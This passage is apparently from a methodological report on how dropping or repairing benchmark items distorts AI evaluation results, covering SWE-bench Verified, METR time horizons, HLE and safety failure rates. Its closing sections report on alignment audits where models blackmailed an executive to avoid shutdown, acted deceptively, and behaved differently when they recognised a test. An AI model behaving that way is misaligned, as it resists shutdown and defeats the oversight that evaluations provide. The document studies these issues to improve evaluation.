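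Live benchmarks, on which models forecast future events, avoid the risk that a model saw the outcome in its training data. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, call for more of them. Live benchmarks can still have the early-resolution problem, though. If the organizers publish interim scores based on the questions resolved so far, "yes" answers will be overrepresented until the deadlines pass.

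### Tasks that a program can grade

Most tests of AI agents on software use tasks that come with automated checks, because a program can run those in minutes and a human reviewer may need much longer. Such an evaluation is narrower than real work in two ways. It leaves out tasks that no program can grade, and on the tasks that remain it counts any solution that passes the checks as a success. Only the first of these is a filter on items. To separate them, let T be the share of tasks on which the agent's work passes the checks, and M the share on which its work is good enough to use:

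$$T_{\text{kept}} - M_{\text{all}} = (T_{\text{kept}} - M_{\text{kept}}) + (M_{\text{kept}} - M_{\text{all}})$$

The first bracket is the error from the narrower standard of success, and the second is the error from the choice of tasks. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, has run two studies of the first error.

For its August 2025 *Research Update*, METR had an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects. The tasks had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent's code passed all of the developers' tests in 38% of runs. METR staff then reviewed one patch (a proposed change to the code) for each of 15 tasks and found that none was ready to merge. All 15 had at least three kinds of problem, such as missing documentation, too few new tests or incorrect formatting.

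Only four of those 15 patches had passed the tests, which is far too few to estimate how often passing patches are good enough to merge. If half of all passing patches were good enough, a sample of four would contain no mergeable patches about 6% of the time. The four were also fairly close to usable. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix them, about a third of the time the original developers had taken to do the whole task.

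METR published the second, much larger study in March 2026. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 real software problems that people had screened for quality. Of the 296 patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests.

Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 patches by human developers that the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR then divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models' scores were on average 24.2 points lower than under automated grading, compared with 34.9 points lower without it. Even with the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly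 half of the patches that passed automated grading.

METR cautions that the models had one attempt each and no feedback, while a human developer would normally revise a patch after a first review. Better instructions might also prevent many of the style problems. The maintainers worked without their usual automated tools. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may be different for current models. There were weak signs that the gap was growing over time, but they mostly disappeared when METR looked only at models that were the best available at release.

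Whether the lower figure is the right one depends on what the user needs. Large open-source projects have strict rules on documentation and style because hundreds of people work on the same code. Someone who wants a script to rename a folder of photographs mainly needs it to work, so the automated tests may be close to the right standard.

Every task in both studies came with tests, so neither measured the second bracket. METR acknowledged this in the August study, noting that work with many explicit tests may be more clearly defined than other work.

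METR ran a small experiment without that filter, described in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). Three models attempted a handful of problems from METR's own code, whether or not a program could check the solutions, and the people who maintained the code graded the results. One problem, adding simple comments to ten files, took a maintainer less than five minutes, but no model completed it in about 30 attempts. But outside contractors also found these problems hard, taking 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers, and the models did about as well as the contractors' times would predict. This is weak evidence in either direction because there were so few problems and the models are now well out of date.

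Kwa and colleagues also rated their main set of tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether resources were limited or the environment kept changing. Models did worse on messier tasks than on less messy ones that took people equally long, although they improved at a similar rate on both. But even the messiest tasks had passed the filter, since all of them were scored automatically.

Models are likely to do better on tasks that a program can grade, because those tasks are also easier to train on. Developers train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. This is easiest when a program can do the scoring, as in mathematics and coding. A benchmark limited to such tasks will therefore probably overstate how well models do on work in general.

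Evidence from late 2026 fits this expectation. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported new METR results on skills that matter for AI research, including some that depend on judgment. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. But their performance on some other tasks kept improving exponentially.

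These results support the direction of the bias but can't establish its size. Designing an evaluation and fixing a bug differ in subject and difficulty as well as ease of grading, and human review may be stricter than an automated test. To isolate the effect of the filter, an evaluator would need experts to grade both kinds of task by one standard, and people to attempt both kinds to measure their difficulty, so that tasks of equal difficulty could be compared.

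### Human attempts that count towards a time horizon

METR's best-known results depend on another filter, which applies to people's attempts at a task instead of to the tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people need, at which the model succeeds half the time. Kwa and colleagues estimated it by fitting a curve to each model's results:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

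Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half.

To find t, METR paid skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and took the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. In HCAST, which supplied most of the longer tasks, this rule kept 286 of about 460 attempts. Researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no human times. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes the same rule for METR's later set of 228 tasks, each attempted by about four people.

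Leaving out people's failed attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are. If three people finish a task in 1, 2 and 4 hours, the geometric mean is 2 hours. Suppose two others work on it for 8 hours each and fail. Entering them at 8 hours raises the mean to about 3.5 hours, which is still too low because they would have needed more than 8 hours to finish. A model that succeeds half the time on such tasks would get a horizon of 2 hours instead of at least 3.5. Unlike most filters that favor successes, this one makes AI models look less capable, because it keeps the successes of the people whose times set the standard.

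Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this bias and expect it to be worst for long tasks, on which people often failed more than half the time. They used the filter because some people failed from boredom or a lack of the right expertise, and such failures are weak evidence of how long a task takes. The payment scheme also encouraged people to give up early and move on to a task they were more likely to finish. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* adds that most attempts effectively had to stop at eight hours, so slower successes were unlikely to be included in the average.

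The filter also makes comparisons with people misleading, since it counts every model run but only successful human ones. When Kwa and colleagues scored the human attempts the way they score models, people who had up to eight hours per task had a time horizon of only about 1.5 hours. They consider that figure artificially low, for the same reasons they discarded the failed attempts.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a blog post from late November, ErnestScribbler (2026) estimated that accounting for failed attempts raised models' time horizons by 28–47%. The horizons' doubling time, the figure forecasters use most, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

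Because of the curve's formula, errors in recorded task length affect the trend less than they affect the individual horizons. If every task is really 1.4 times as long as METR recorded, every model's horizon is also 1.4 times as long, and the doubling time stays the same. The trend changes only if the error is larger for long tasks than for short ones. Kwa and colleagues suspected that it was, in which case models have been improving somewhat faster than METR reported.

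Other errors in the human times have the opposite effect. METR (2026) found that one person's time could easily misstate a task's length by a factor of two or three, and that researchers' estimates were even less reliable. When measurements are this noisy, the tasks that appear longest tend to be ones whose length someone overestimated. METR roughly calculated that correcting for this would lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though it could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%. A 30% reduction would cancel most or all of the increase from counting failed attempts, but the two figures come from different methods and neither is precise.

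Measured task lengths also depend on who does the tasks. On its measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR says that its task lengths probably overstate how long experts would take in their usual work, because the people it paid were new to each task. A two-hour horizon therefore describes tasks that take a newly hired contractor two hours, and an employee who knows the code might need only a fraction of that time.

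METR considers task selection a bigger source of uncertainty than the statistical method, and its published margins of error, often a factor of two in each direction, reflect that. The margins account for chance in which tasks of this kind ended up in the set, but not for a consistent bias in how METR creates tasks. METR (2026) explains in a post on the measure's limits that it mostly builds tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within one or two years. It tries to make them equally fair to people and models, but accepts that some selection bias is possible.

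ErnestScribbler could not test for one other bias, which might affect the doubling time. If stronger professionals tended to take on the harder tasks, those tasks look too short compared with the easy ones, and progress has been faster than the published trend. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this, which would show who attempted which task.

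## Removing faulty items after models have answered them

The company's four screens removed questions before its current assistant had answered any of them. Developers also remove items after a test, when someone reads a model's wrong answers and finds that the answer key was wrong or the question was unclear. Correcting these faults improves the test, but if reviewers check only the items a model failed, every removal raises the model's score, even when the item had no fault.

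### Reviewing only the failures

Suppose that 100 of a test's 1,000 items have wrong keys. A model gets 765 of the 900 sound items right, so its true accuracy is 85%. It also happens to give the same wrong answer as the key on 20 of the faulty items. Its score depends on what the reviewers remove:

| Items removed | Marked right | Items left | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 785 | 1,000 | 78.5% |
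| The 80 faulty items it failed | 785 | 920 | 85.3% |
| Those 80, plus 27 sound items it failed | 785 | 893 | 87.9% |
| All 100 faulty items | 765 | 900 | 85.0% |
| All 100 faulty items, plus a fifth of the sound ones | 612 | 720 | 85.0% |

Removing the 80 faulty items brings the score close to the model's true score. It is still slightly too high because the model still gets credit for 20 wrong answers that matched wrong answer keys.

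Removing the 27 sound items distorts the score more. The model failed 135 sound items, and reviewers searching them for faults could easily judge a fifth to be ambiguous, perhaps with a fair argument for each. By the same standard, they would also have found about 153 ambiguous items among the 765 that the model got right, but they never checked those. As the last row shows, strict reviewers do not bias the score if they are equally strict about successes and failures. The underlying problem is verification bias, since the model's answers determine which items people check.

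The same audit can make a model look underconfident. If this model states 85% confidence on every item, it seems overconfident by 6.5 points before the audit and underconfident by 2.9 points after reviewers remove the 107 items.

Removing these items also gives the audited model an advantage over others. Suppose a second model has the same accuracy on both kinds of item, but its errors are unrelated to the first model's. It was marked right on about 39 of the 107 removed items, so it scores about 83.5% on the remaining 893. The audited model now leads by more than 4 points, although the two are equally good.

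### How SWE-bench Verified lost two thirds of its problems

SWE-bench, a coding benchmark released in 2023, uses issues that people had reported and fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets the issue and the code, and its patch has to pass hidden tests. Some of those tests require things that the issue doesn't mention. In one problem, a user had reported that the scikit-learn library ignored a setting called "copy". A patch passed only if it produced a warning in the exact words that the developers chose in a later discussion.

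OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an attempt to remove faulty problems from SWE-bench. The company had 93 software developers review a random sample of 1,699 problems. Three developers independently rated each problem from 0 to 3 for how vague the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI dropped a problem if any of the three gave a rating of 2 or more, or reported another major fault. This removed 68.3% of the sample, leaving about 540 problems. OpenAI chose the final 500 from these, including as many of the hard ones as possible.

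The developers reviewed a random sample regardless of which problems models had solved, so this review was not one-sided. But it was very strict, and OpenAI said it was probably "overzealous". If three reviewers checked each problem and each independently flagged 10% of sound problems by mistake, removing every problem with at least one flag would discard 27% of the sound ones.

On the new set, GPT-4o's score rose from 16% to 33.2%. To find out whether the review had simply removed hard problems, OpenAI compared scores within groups of problems that reviewers expected to take a developer a similar amount of time. Scores rose within these groups too, most clearly in the two easiest, which suggests that many of the dropped problems had been impossible.

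Some of the dropped problems were merely harder, though. The weighted average in the second section implies that GPT-4o solved roughly 8% of the problems that were dropped. Reviewers also flagged 38.3% of the sample for vague descriptions, and real bug reports are often vague. A score on SWE-bench Verified is therefore a better guide to how a model handles clear requests than to how it handles typical ones.

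### The problems that o3 often failed

By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, only 6 points higher than six months earlier. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

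In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests were too narrow and required details of one particular solution. The tests for one pylint problem import a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentions, so many valid solutions fail. In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for features that the description left out. One sympy problem describes a single bug, but its tests cover three. Another 5.1% had various other faults.

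The 82 faulty problems put the benchmark's faulty share at 16% or more, well above the 5–10% that the research group Epoch AI had estimated in *SWE-bench Verified*. But the 59.4% rate cannot be applied to the other 362 problems, because the audit did not cover them. Their tests are also less likely to reject every reasonable solution, since o3 solved these problems consistently.

A model can also pass a faulty problem. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly call for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the release notes of a later version of the software. If OpenAI had removed only the faulty problems that a model failed, GPT-5.2 would have kept its credit for these 31. OpenAI instead stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended another,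 SWE-bench Pro.

METR found far less evidence of unfair tests in the same benchmark. When it studied whether maintainers would merge models' patches, it also showed them 31 that had failed the automated tests. These covered 27 problems, and the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one.

Both results can be right. OpenAI picked problems that a strong model often failed, which is where unfair tests should be most common. METR used patches by several models, some much weaker, and covered only three of the 12 projects, leaving out pylint and sympy among others. The two also counted different things. If a test demands an unstated function name but the patch doesn't fix the bug, OpenAI would count the problem as faulty, while METR would count the rejection as correct. The maintainers were also strict, even about human patches, so they may have rejected some model patches that worked.

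METR's question bears more directly on how much faulty tests lower a score, but 27 problems are too few to answer it. An observed rate of one in 27 is compatible with a true rate as high as 19%. The rate also depends on the model, because faulty problems make up a larger share of failures as models improve. If a model fails all 82 faulty problems, they account for 27% of its failures when it scores 40% and 82% when it scores 80%.

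### Tasks that would not run

Evaluators sometimes leave out tasks because of technical faults. Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems because the other 16 do not run reliably on its computers. For example, some of the 16 have tests that need internet access, and others rely on incompatible software versions. Developers have done the same. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 problems, and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 but later fixed the faults and used all 500.

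The effect on scores is usually tiny. Epoch AI calculated that GPT-5 mini's score on a public leaderboard would fall from 59.9% to 59.8% without the 16 problems. In the worst case, a model that solved everything else and none of the 16 would gain 3.2 points from their removal. This case is very unlikely because at least one leaderboard run solved 11 of them.

Different exclusions can still affect close comparisons. A model that solves 75% of 477 problems would score 71.6% on all 500 if it failed the other 23, and 76.2% if it solved them all. An evaluator can avoid the problem by comparing models only on tasks that all of them attempted.

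These exclusions are fairly safe because they depend on the evaluator's equipment and software, and the same list can apply to every model. Deciding after each run whether a crash was a technical fault is riskier, because an evaluator who investigates only failed runs will discard only items that lower the score.

### Repairing items instead of removing them

Reviewers can often correct a faulty item and keep it in the test. Humanity's Last Exam was a good candidate for this because its screen kept questions that models failed, which let through questions with wrong answer keys. *HLE-Verified* describes a review of all 2,500 questions. Experts judged each question and its answer, and several models attempted it eight times as a further check. The reviewers approved 668 questions unchanged, and two independent expert teams proposed corrections for 1,143 others. The remaining 689 are still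 uncertain.

Most models scored 7–10 points higher after the revision, and 30–40 points higher on items where the team had changed the question or its answer. GPT-5.2's calibration error on those items fell from 63 to 28. Much of its apparent overconfidence on them had therefore come from faults in the questions or answers.

The models also did better on repaired items than on the rest. The last column is an estimate from the published scores:

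| Model | Repaired items, before | Repaired items, after | All other items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20% | 50% | about 46% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | 49% | about 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14% | 52% | about 40% |
| Grok 4.1 | 8% | 43% | about 24% |

The explanation may be harmless, since some of the other items probably still have wrong keys and a clearer question may be easier. But the repair process could also have favored the models. Experts could re-examine an item when strong models systematically failed it, and models suggested repairs after seeing earlier models' answers. Experts made the final decisions, but if those suggestions influenced them, some new keys may be closer to what models tend to say than to the truth. Another group of experts could test this by answering a sample of the repaired questions without seeing any model's answers.

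*HLE-Verified* keeps the 689 uncertain questions as a separate set, with notes on the expertise needed to settle them. Dropping them would reduce how much the exam tests engineering and the humanities. Reviewers could not determine whether the question was valid for about 67–77% of the physics, engineering and humanities items they had not approved at first. Of the corresponding items in mathematics and biology, over 92% had valid questions, although many had wrong answers.

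Epoch AI also mostly made repairs when it revised FrontierMath, its benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists these changes, made in June:

| Part of the benchmark | Corrected | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 123 | 5 |
| Tier 4 (the hardest) | 12 | 7 |

In its FrontierMath v2 audit, Epoch AI removed only 12 of the 147 problems it changed. backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which summarizes Epoch's announcement, reports that scores rose and rankings stayed broadly similar. Epoch still links to the old version, so other researchers can check what changed.

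### Using many models to find suspicious items

Reviewers cannot read every item in a large benchmark, so researchers have developed statistical methods for choosing which ones to check. The method of Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, starts from the Rasch model, a formula from school testing:

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta - z)}}$$

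Here θ is the ability of the model taking the test and z is the difficulty of the item. A more able model is more likely to answer any item correctly, so models that get one item right should tend to get the others right too. If success on an item has a weak or negative correlation with success on the others, perhaps because strong models fail it and weak ones pass, the item may be faulty.

Truong and colleagues applied this to nine benchmarks and had people with relevant expertise check the 50 most suspicious items in each. In the best case, 84% of these items had real faults. Some faults were in the grading. One question in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, asks for a total price, and the grading program accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". Such faults can change rankings. An earlier revision of GSM8K moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second place.

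Although the method uses successes as well as failures, removing items that strong models fail and weak ones pass widens the gap between their scores. A model with unusual strengths could also make a sound item look suspicious, and Truong and colleagues note that correlations can be negative when items test different skills. They recommend using 60–80 models from at least ten organizations and having people review the flagged items.

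Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used 114 models and about 21,000 items from seven benchmarks. For each item, they compared a curve in which the chance of matching the answer key rises towards 100% as models get stronger with one in which it falls towards zero. They flagged the item if the falling curve fit better. Another AI model judged 81% of the 874 flagged items to be mislabeled or to have no single best answer, compared with 3% of the others. It combined the assessments of several strong models, so it could have missed errors that strong models share.

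At a rate of 3%, the more than 18,000 unflagged items would include about 550 faulty or subjective ones, so the method found only a little more than half of all such items.

Faulty items can also provide evidence about how a model was trained. Land and Bikel found that one reward model, a model trained to score other models' responses, agreed with 78% of the wrong labels they had detected, while its peers agreed with 38%. The model's training data may have overlapped with the benchmarks, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to them. An audit of its failures alone would have missed most of these items, because agreeing with a wrong label is scored as correct.

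Simple disagreement with the key is a much weaker sign of a fault in some fields. In its audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks, *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* flagged 1,140 questions on which at least half of the models gave the same answer and the key gave another. A model with access to authoritative sources then checked 998 of them:

| Result of the check | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
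| The key was right | 653 | 65.4% |
| The key was wrong and the models were right | 238 | 23.8% |
| Both were wrong | 16 | 1.6% |
| Uncertain | 91 | 9.1% |

Human reviewers confirmed 46 of 50 sampled decisions. Deleting every flagged question would have removed nearly three sound questions for each one with a wrong answer key. Those sound questions are especially useful for measuring reliability because many models make the same mistake on them.

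*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* does not extrapolate the 23.8% to whole benchmarks, because disagreement between the models and the answer key determined which questions were checked. The rate may not apply to other flagged sets either. On Land and Bikel's benchmarks, flagging by simple disagreement was correct for about two thirds of 874 items.

### Reviewing successes along with failures

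Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues (2026) checked directly whether the reviewers of *BioEVAL*, a set of bioengineering questions from 22 research groups, were being too strict. They tested 21 models on 380 multiple-choice questions, then took the 20 that the fewest models had answered correctly and 20 that all the models had answered correctly. They shuffled these 40 questions into a single list and sent it to experts in 17 of the groups without telling them how the models had done.

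| | Keep | Revise | Remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 questions that models failed most | 4 | 14 | 2 |
| 20 questions that every model got right | 15 | 5 | 0 |

The experts wanted changes to 16 of the questions that models had failed most, often because the wording was unclear or more than one answer was defensible. They also wanted changes to a quarter of the questions that every model had got right. A difference this large between the two groups is very unlikely to be chance, so widespread failure was a sign that a question had problems. But some of the 16 complaints probably reflect how critical these experts would be of any question, rather than why the models failed.

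Ye and colleagues withheld all 21 questions that needed changes, 16 hard and five easy, and recalculated the scores on the other 359. The best model scored 90%. If it had missed all 16 withheld hard questions, its score on the original 380 would have been about 86%. Withholding the five easy questions barely lowered its new score because there were so few.

The removals were therefore still lopsided. The experts reviewed all 20 of the hardest questions, but only 20 of the 31 that every model had answered correctly and none of the 329 in between. Some of those 329 probably have similar faults, and models got many of them right. For later releases, Ye and colleagues plan to have several experts review submitted questions and to fix the final set before any model answers it.

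## What filtering does to estimates of safety

A filter that drops 5% of a test's items can change measured accuracy by at most five points. Much smaller errors matter in safety work, where evaluators may be looking for a failure that occurs once in a thousand responses. An error of 0.09 points can make such a failure look ten times rarer than it is.

### Twenty failures among 500 dropped prompts

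Suppose a developer collects 10,000 prompts to find out how often a model gives a harmful response, and drops 500 of them before the test (all figures invented):

| | Prompts | Harmful responses | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 9,500 | 2 | 0.021% |
| Dropped | 500 | 20 | 4% |
| All | 10,000 | 22 | 0.22% |

The developer reports a failure rate of 0.021%, but the true rate is 0.22%. As accuracy, this is 99.98% instead of 99.78%, a difference few readers would notice. If users sent a million such prompts a day, the developer would expect about 210 harmful responses and get 2,200.

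Let r be the failure rate on the dropped prompts divided by the rate on the kept ones. With a retention rate of π,

$$\frac{\text{true rate}}{\text{measured rate}} = \pi + (1-\pi)\,r$$

Here r is 190, so the true rate is about 10.5 times the measured one. r can be this large only because the failure is rare. If the model failed on 20% of the kept prompts, r could be at most 5, because the failure rate on the removed prompts cannot exceed 100%, and the true rate would be at most 1.2 times the measured one. With a measured rate of 0.021%, r can be as high as 4,750.

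Dropping a small share of the prompts can make a rare failure rate look much lower than it is, but only slightly higher. If the model had failed on none of the 500 dropped prompts, the true rate would have been 0.020%, just below the measured rate.

The margin of error does not reflect the bias that filtering introduces. For 2 failures in 9,500 prompts, the 95% interval runs from about 0.003% to 0.08%, well below the true rate.

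### When a test finds no failures

Many safety tests find no failures. If a model fails on a share p of prompts, the chance of seeing no failures in n random prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, known as the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After no failures in 9,500 prompts, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.032%.

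That limit applies only to prompts like the ones the model answered. The model could fail on all 500 dropped prompts and still produce the same result, so the limit for the full pool is just over 5%, about 160 times as high.

The rule of three also assumes that the prompts are independent draws. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, published with the model, describes a suite of simulated situations in which a model could, for instance, blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. In about 52,000 runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted deceptively twice, both times in the half of the runs where it did not reason at length first. The other half had no failures, so the rule gives an upper limit of about 0.012% on the failure rate. But according to Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card*, the suite consists of many similar variants of three core scenarios. The runs therefore give a precise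 failure rate for those three scenarios, but as evidence about a new kind of situation they amount to closer to three observations than 26,000.

### Harm labels that annotators agree on

People who build safety tests often keep only the cases that annotators agree on. For *HATECHECK* (2020), Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues wrote 3,901 short messages to test programs that detect hate speech, and had five people label each one. For 22 messages, fewer than four of the five agreed with the intended label. The team removed those 22 and every other message built from the same templates, 173 in all, because removing only the 22 would have left fewer messages about some targeted groups than about others.

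The 173 removed messages were 4.4% of the total, so removing them changed each program's accuracy by at most 4.4 percentage points. The team also published its annotations for the removed messages, so others can measure the actual change.

Röttger and colleagues' earlier decision about which abilities to test may matter more. They listed 59 that a detector might need and tested 29. They left out abilities that depend on context, such as an earlier message, and those on which people lacked a broad consensus, such as judging hateful jokes. Results varied widely between the abilities they did test. Perspective, a commercial detector from Jigsaw, was right on 98.6% of messages that openly expressed hatred of a group but only 15.6% of messages that quoted hate speech to condemn it. Researchers already considered humor a serious difficulty for detectors, so leaving it out probably made them look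 better, but a test without jokes can't show by how much. Leaving out disputed cases suited the team's purpose of finding specific weaknesses, because a wrong classification proves a weakness only if people agree on the right one.

The effect of an agreement filter on safety labels depends on whose judgments it uses. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) covers 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. The team had 123 Americans rate every conversation and later excluded 19 of them for careless work. A trust-and-safety expert also labeled each conversation. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority vote in 34% of conversations. Only the expert considered the conversation unsafe in 30% of all conversations, and only the crowd did in 4%.

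Keeping only the conversations on which the expert and the crowd agreed would therefore remove mostly ones that the expert found unsafe. If the expert had called half of the conversations unsafe, roughly the share the sampling aimed for, the filter would lower the share the expert considered unsafe from 50% to 30%. If the crowd was right, most of the removed cases were false alarms. Agreement also depends on who the raters are. Aroyo and colleagues used three measures of agreement. By two of them, White raters agreed with one another more than other groups did, and multiracial raters less. By the third, Latine raters agreed the most. A filter that requires unanimity would therefore keep different conversations depending on who rated them.

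The same cases seem to be difficult for programs and people. *SQUARE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2023) trained a classifier to recognize acceptable answers to sensitive questions in Korean. During training, its predictions fluctuated most on answers that annotators disagreed about. This suggests that dropping disputed answers from a test would raise such a classifier's score, though the team required unanimity only when choosing examples for generating new data.

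More direct evidence comes from research on driving. In *Ambiguous Annotations* (2024), Schwirten, Scholz and colleagues tested a program that finds pedestrians in street photographs. They used a model to estimate how annotators would split over whether each figure was a person, then converted the split into an ambiguity score from 0 to 1. A 7–3 split scores 0.6, and a 6–4 split scores 0.8. When they removed figures with high scores from the test set, every measure of performance improved.

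Many of the dropped figures were people who were partly hidden. A car needs to avoid them as much as anyone in plain view, so the filtered test makes the detector look safer than it is. Some highly ambiguous figures may not be people at all, and it is often impossible to tell from a single photograph, so it is fair not to penalize a program for missing them.

Schwirten and colleagues also trained a version of the detector on data without highly ambiguous figures. It raised fewer false alarms but found slightly fewer of the real pedestrians, with the largest loss among hidden ones. This may be a good trade if false alarms make a car brake for no reason. But a developer who also filters the test set will see the improvement and overlook much of the loss.

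### Conversations in which a model mentions a test

Developers often look for dangerous behavior with automated audits. One language model, the auditor, plays the user and invents the surroundings, such as files and command output. The model under test responds, and a third model judges the transcript. Sometimes the tested model remarks that the situation looks like a test. The usual reason for excluding such cases is that a model may behave better when it recognizes a test. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) states that this awareness has already affected the results of alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

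One way to reduce the problem is to filter the auditor's messages. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic had another model check each message before the tested model received it and reject obviously unrealistic ones. Two later projects tried similar changes. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), an update of its public auditing tool, combined such a check with rewritten scenarios. Researchers in an Anthropic fellowship program gave the auditor real instructions, tool descriptions and code from deployed systems. All three projects compared results with and without the change:

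| Change to the audit | Realism | Measured misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| Check on messages (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | Test awareness about 25% lower | About 5% higher |
| Check and rewritten scenarios (Petri 2.0) | Test awareness 47.3% lower (median for Claude models) | Broadly similar for most models |
| Real deployment material | Won 32.8% of realism comparisons, up from 4.6% | No significant change in cheating on tasks |

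These filters raised measured misbehavior slightly or not at all, so unrealistic messages do not seem to have hidden much of it. But none made the audits fully realistic. Even with the check, Claude Sonnet 4.5 called out or refused suspicious scenarios in about 13% of transcripts. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) reports that a newer method, in which the auditor repeatedly criticizes and rewrites its own messages, raised the win rate in realism comparisons from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

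Greater realism can also lower measured misbehavior for a reason unrelated to safety. In *Petri 2.0*, several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative after the realism changes. Anthropic read the transcripts and found that the rewritten scenarios often placed the opportunity to misbehave later and among more routine material, and some models missed it.

### Dropping a conversation after the model has responded

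An evaluator can run the audit and then discard every transcript in which the model mentioned a test. Whether a transcript counts then depends on the model's response. Suppose a model mentions a test in 200 of 1,000 transcripts and misbehaves in 40 of the other 800. The filtered rate of misbehavior is 5%. The rate over all transcripts is 4.2% if the model misbehaved in 2 of the discarded 200, and 7% if it misbehaved in 30 of them, so the filter raises the measured rate in the first case and lowers it in the second.

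The second case is possible because believing a situation is fictional might lead a model to do something harmful. Anthropic says earlier models may have recognized some tests and "played along". *Should unreasonable beliefs count as alignment failures?* cites a post by Rajamanoharan and Nanda titled "Models May Behave Worse When Eval Aware". The direction of the bias may therefore differ between models and scenarios, and an evaluator can find it only by reporting the rate with and without the excluded transcripts.

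Sometimes the auditing tool itself does the filtering. In an audit by the UK government's AI Security Institute, the auditor could return to an earlier point in a conversation and try another approach, so one scenario could have several branches. It often did this when the tested model refused or mentioned a test. If a model mentions a test in the first two of three branches but not the last, an evaluator who looks only at the last will record no awareness of being tested. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, therefore measured awareness in three ways, in the last branch, in any branch and as an average over branches. Awareness was generally lower in the last branch. They also point out that the auditor may have failed to notice awareness in that branch, rather than found a branch without any.

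Souly and colleagues give a reason to keep some of the test-aware conversations. They distinguish between awareness caused by a clumsy simulation, such as an implausible result from a command, and awareness caused by the task itself. A real request to help retrain a model might look as suspicious as a simulated one. If so, the model would probably mention a test in real use too, and dropping those conversations would make the evaluation less representative of real use.

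Filtering on what a model writes also removes a larger share of results for some models than for others. Averaged over branches, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 36.3% of cases when it reasoned first, and a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. GPT-5 never did, but Souly and colleagues could not read its reasoning. Dropping these cases would remove over a third of Sonnet 4.5's results and none of GPT-5's. The share can also change as developers train a model. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on work by Apollo Research and OpenAI, reports that awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late version from the same training run. A filter would drop about ten times as many results for the later version, so a comparison of the two would no longer cover the same mix of scenarios.

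A model can also show signs of awareness without writing anything about it. Researchers look for these signs in a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while producing text. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, gives these shares of the model's turns in audits:

| What the researchers found | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| No awareness | 83.0% |
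| Unclear internal signs | 9.4% |
| Internal signs only | 6.5% |
| Written mention only | 0.8% |
| Both | 0.3% |

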